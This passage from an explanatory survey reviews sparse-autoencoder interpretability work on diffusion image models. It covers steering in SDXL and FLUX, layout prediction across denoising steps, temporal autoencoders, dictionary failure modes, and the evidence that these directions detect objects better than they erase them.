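The dictionaries learned from one-step pictures also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step setting and in the original SDXL, which takes 20 or more steps. SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which combines a prediction made with the caption and one made without it, so the researchers had to decide which to steer. Suppose steering changes a prediction by e and the guidance scale w is 3. Steering both predictions in the same direction changes the guided result by e, because the difference between them stays the same. Steering only the prediction with the caption changes the result by 3e. Steering the two in opposite directions,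 adding e to the prediction with the caption and subtracting it from the other, changes the result by 3 × 2e − e = 5e. Surkov and colleagues found that this last option worked best in practice.

They also trained a dictionary of 12,288 directions on layer 18 of FLUX Schnell, a diffusion transformer, using one million captions and keeping 20 directions per patch. Adding these directions changed pictures in recognisable ways, both in FLUX Schnell and in FLUX Dev, a related model that takes more steps. The evidence for FLUX consists of example pictures, so it is much weaker than the evidence for SDXL Turbo.

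### Layout at the first denoising step

Researchers cannot study how features develop during generation in a model that finishes in one step, so Tinaz and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. They recorded activations for 200,000 captions in three of the model's blocks and trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of the process.

The researchers named the directions by using other networks, rather than a language model, to tag and outline the objects in 40,000 new pictures. They named a direction "church", for example, if the area where it was active overlapped with a church with a score above 0.5 on the measure described earlier for Vision Banana. This method can use far more pictures per direction, but it suits objects better than styles. The researchers found directions for styles partly by looking at pictures.

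To predict where an object would appear, they compared the word for it with the names of the active directions in each patch and marked the patches that matched closely. They did this for the nouns in 5,000 captions. At the first step, when the denoiser's predicted picture shows no visible trace of the scene, activations from the middle block gave an average overlap score of about 0.26, which means that two regions of equal size would share about 41% of their area. The score rose until the middle of the process and then levelled off.

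With this sampling method, the starting noise and the caption determine the final picture, so the layout is fixed in principle from the start. Surprisingly, the network already computes some of that layout in its first pass. How impressive a score of 0.26 is depends on the score one would get by always guessing the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to put the main object.

Tinaz and colleagues then steered the model at different stages. They tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, and separately to apply the look of a cartoon, a beach or a painting.

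| Stage | Confining an object | Applying a style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Works at high strength | Changes the layout but not the style |
| Middle | Fails and distorts the picture | Works and keeps the layout |
| Final | Changes only small details | Changes only fine texture |

In one middle-stage test, the researchers tried to move a book to the top left, but a teacup there turned into a book instead. They suspect that early steering needs high strength because the U-Net has connections that bypass its middle layer, where they made the changes. The tests covered few objects and styles, but they show that the same direction can have different effects at different noise levels.

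### Following a feature as the noise falls

If each noise level has its own dictionary, researchers cannot tell from the dictionaries alone whether, for example, direction 812 at one noise level and direction 97 at the next represent the same feature. Huang and colleagues' method, TIDE, uses one dictionary for all noise levels and gives the encoder the noise level as an extra input.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, take a different approach. Their autoencoder receives a patch's activations from six points in the process together, so each direction covers the whole sequence. But activations change slowly, and a feature that appears at the third point will still be there at the fourth, fifth and sixth. To separate new content from old, they first predict each set of activations from the previous one and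 keep only the remainder:

remainder = activations now − (fitted weights × activations before + constant)

Suppose a feature has the strengths 0, 0, 2, 1.8, 1.62 and 1.46, and the fitted prediction is 0.9 times the previous value. Subtracting the prediction from each strength leaves 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0 after rounding, and the only nonzero value marks when the feature appeared. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64% of the new method's directions acted mainly at one transition between points, compared with 4% when the autoencoder received the unprocessed activations.

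The researchers tested this by changing the caption at one of four known points during generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger. A simple classifier then used the change in the strengths to predict which point it was. It was right 45% of the time with the new method and 31% with unprocessed activations, compared with 25% for guessing. Using a separate dictionary for each point gave the highest accuracy, 63%, because each direction belongs to only one point, but these dictionaries cannot be used to track a feature from one point to the next.

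In a similar test on the diffusion transformer DiT, the classifier used only the five most informative directions. It was right 62% of the time with the new method and 54% with a dictionary modelled on TIDE, compared with 33% for guessing. Yeung and colleagues say that their method shows when and where a feature changes but does not establish what it means or what causal role it plays.

### What a dictionary leaves out

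A reconstruction always loses some of the information in the activations. Yeung and colleagues' new method recovered 47% of the variance, and the version with unprocessed activations recovered 58%, both under a strict limit of about 50 directions for all six points together. Surkov and colleagues found that larger dictionaries and higher values of k recovered more, but a higher k also gives people more directions to interpret for each patch. The missing part may contain features that matter, so a model may have learned watermarks even if the method finds no direction for them.

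The survey by Barez and colleagues lists several further problems. Some directions are dead, meaning they are almost never active. Surkov and colleagues counted a direction as dead if it stayed at zero for 10 million training examples. They added a loss term that trains dead directions to reconstruct the activations, and no dead directions remained at the end of training. Other directions may be near-duplicates, which makes a dictionary seem to contain more distinct directions than it does.

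A single concept can also split across several directions. The limit k encourages this, because a "spotted dog" direction uses one of the k places, while separate "dog" and "spots" directions use two. In a related problem, absorption, a "dog" direction stays inactive for beagles because a "beagle" direction already covers them. Tinaz and colleagues saw something similar when the region they predicted for a church at the final step left out its doors and windows, probably because more specific directions covered those parts. A researcher who relied on the name "church" would wrongly conclude that the model did not treat the doors as part of the building.

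Training runs that start from different random weights can also produce different dictionaries. Surkov and colleagues cite preliminary results from language models in which separate runs found largely the same features, but Barez and colleagues list instability among the known failures. Yeung and colleagues trained each version of their autoencoder only once, so their results do not show whether a second run would find the same directions.

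The names are another weak point, since they are usually based on the pictures that activate a direction most strongly. Surkov and colleagues tested the names for down.2.1 by finding the 100 captions most similar to each name and generating pictures from them. On average, the direction was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures and covered more than a tenth of the picture in 40%. With random captions, it was active somewhere in only 6%. The names are therefore informative, but they often fail to predict activation. Some failures may occur because SDXL Turbo does not always draw what the caption describes. Others probably come from names that are too broad, such as "eyewear" for a direction that represents round sunglasses.

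### Detecting a horse and erasing it

If a direction represents horses, suppressing it should stop the model from generating them. *SAeUron* (2025) reported success with this approach in Stable Diffusion, and *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) develops it further. But Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) that the directions are much better for detecting objects than for removing them.

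To find the directions for horses, they compute a score for each one:

score = its share of the total strength in horse pictures − its share in other pictures

A direction that accounts for 6% of the total strength in horse pictures and 0.5% in other pictures scores 5.5 points. During generation, the program marks a patch as containing a horse if any high-scoring direction is stronger there than its own average.

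SAeUron then suppresses the horse by changing the strength of those directions in the marked patches:

new strength = multiplier × average strength in horse pictures × old strength

The multiplier is negative, between −1 and −30. Multiplying an old strength of 2 by an average of 1.5 and a multiplier of −10 gives a new strength of −30. A patch without a horse has a strength of 0, so it stays at 0. The autoencoder's ReLU normally removes negative strengths, so introducing them gives the rest of the generator activations unlike any in its training. Multipliers closer to 0 reduce this problem but often leave the horse in the picture, probably because other directions and other layers also carry information about it.

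Cassano and colleagues tested four autoencoders. Three of them, SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE, worked on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. The fourth was Surkov and colleagues' autoencoder for SDXL Turbo. For comparison, they also tried patch replacement, which uses the autoencoder only to mark the patches containing the horse. This method then overwrites the activations of each marked patch and its neighbours with those of a random unmarked patch from the same picture.

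The table gives the share of activation values outside their normal range when steering with a typical multiplier. It also gives the share of pictures with visible flaws, such as grey blobs, and the share in which a classifier no longer recognised the object.

| Autoencoder | Outside normal range | Flawed, steering | Flawed, replacement | Object gone, steering | Object gone, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
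| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Without steering, only 1% or 2% of the pictures had such flaws. The paper also describes the figure of 83.7% as "half", so it may not be exact. Steering made some activation vectors about ten times as long as usual. Replacement removed most of the flaws and erased the objects about as often as steering did, or more often with G-SAE. This supports the explanation that the abnormal activations cause the flaws, since replacement uses only activations that the generator produced for that picture.

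The researchers used a vision-language model to detect flaws and checked its answers against those of 18 people on 150 pictures. People found flaws in 90.7% of the pictures steered with SAEmnesia, while the model found them in 39.5%. With replacement, people found flaws in 10% and the model in 14%. The model's results therefore understated the difference between the two methods. When 26 people compared pairs of pictures, they preferred replacement in 885 of the 927 judgements that expressed a preference. In most of the 256 judgements without a preference, they rated both pictures as bad.

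#### How reliable is the detection?

The example masks in the study fit the objects closely, particularly at low noise. But when the program replaced only the marked patches and not their neighbours, SAeUron's success rate fell from 85% to 49%. Cassano and colleagues attribute this to information about an object spreading into nearby patches, which the mask leaves out. G-SAE's rate fell only from 94% to 93%, so the problem depends on the autoencoder.

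Detection quality also seems to vary between objects. Replacement reduced SAeUron's flawed pictures from 98% to 4% for birds, but only from 57% to 53% for dogs, and made no difference for people. In an appendix on SAEmnesia, Cassano and colleagues attribute such variation to how well the autoencoder detects each object. For SDXL Turbo, neither method removed the object from more than about one picture in seven. The autoencoder may have missed the object, or the model's other blocks may have drawn it anyway. The study supports the claim that these directions can locate many objects, but not that they do so reliably for all objects.

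Both methods leave the weights unchanged, so the concept remains in the model. When the researchers searched for a few extra words that would bring the object back, SAEmnesia's success rate fell from 98% to 58% with steering and from 91% to 56% with replacement. SalUn, an older method that changes the weights, averaged 94.3% for removing the object and preserving everything else, close to the 95.3% for G-SAE with replacement, the best combination with an autoencoder.

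### Why other studies report success

The studies' different aims explain much of the apparent conflict between Cassano and colleagues' results and those of Surkov, Tinaz and their colleagues, who steered with the same kind of directions and obtained recognisable edits.

Most of the successful edits added or exchanged something. In RIEBench, the strengths for the pig came from a real picture of a pig, so they were within or close to the normal range. Deleting an object pushes strengths below zero, to values that did not occur in the generator's training. Deletion was also the only kind of edit at which Surkov and colleagues' directions did worse than the alternatives, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

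The benchmark that SAeUron used counts an object as erased when a classifier no longer recognises it, so a grey blob in place of a horse counts as a success. SAeUron's 87% success rate is therefore compatible with flaws in 57% of its pictures.

Timing may explain some of the remaining steering failures. Tinaz and colleagues could move objects only early in generation and change styles only in the middle. Steering too late can distort a picture without changing its content, regardless of what the direction represents.

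The method of changing the activations seems to matter less. SAeUron replaces them with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which adds error. Surkov, Tinaz and their colleagues avoid this error by adding the direction to the original activations. But Cassano and colleagues still got abnormal activations when they used the additive method for G-SAE and SDXL Turbo. The additive method can also produce negative strengths. For example, subtracting 1 from a strength of 0 makes it −1. Tinaz and colleagues treat subtracting a direction as equivalent to setting its strength to zero, but this is true only if the amount subtracted equals the current strength.

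Studies of language models support the same conclusion. Cassano and colleagues cite a benchmark by Wu and others in which sparse autoencoders were worse at steering than simple baselines, and work by Mayne and others that found useful steering often needs negative strengths.

### Directions for chosen concepts

Researchers can use labels to keep a concept from splitting across many directions. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled concepts during the autoencoder's training to tie each concept to a single direction. Removing horses then requires changing only one direction. G-SAE, which other researchers developed for language models, also ties directions to labelled concepts.

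SAEmnesia raised the average score for removing objects and preserving the rest from SAeUron's 82.3% to 91.5%, and cut the number of settings to try by 96.67%. Labels also seem to help with detection, since G-SAE hardly needed neighbouring patches. But they do not solve the steering problem, because about half of SAEmnesia's pictures still had visible flaws.

The slides for *SAEmnesia* justify using labels on the grounds that "we know in advance the concepts to remove". This is true for a developer who wants to block a particular object, but not for someone who wants to find out what a model has learned. Labels for 20 objects would not train an autoencoder to give a separate direction to the lawn behind the dogs or the watermark on the product photographs.

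Labels can also bring back the shortcuts that affect classifiers, so a direction named "dog" may respond to grass instead. A researcher would have to test the direction on dogs indoors and on empty lawns to detect the error. An autoencoder trained without labels might give grass its own direction, but someone would still have to notice it among thousands of others.
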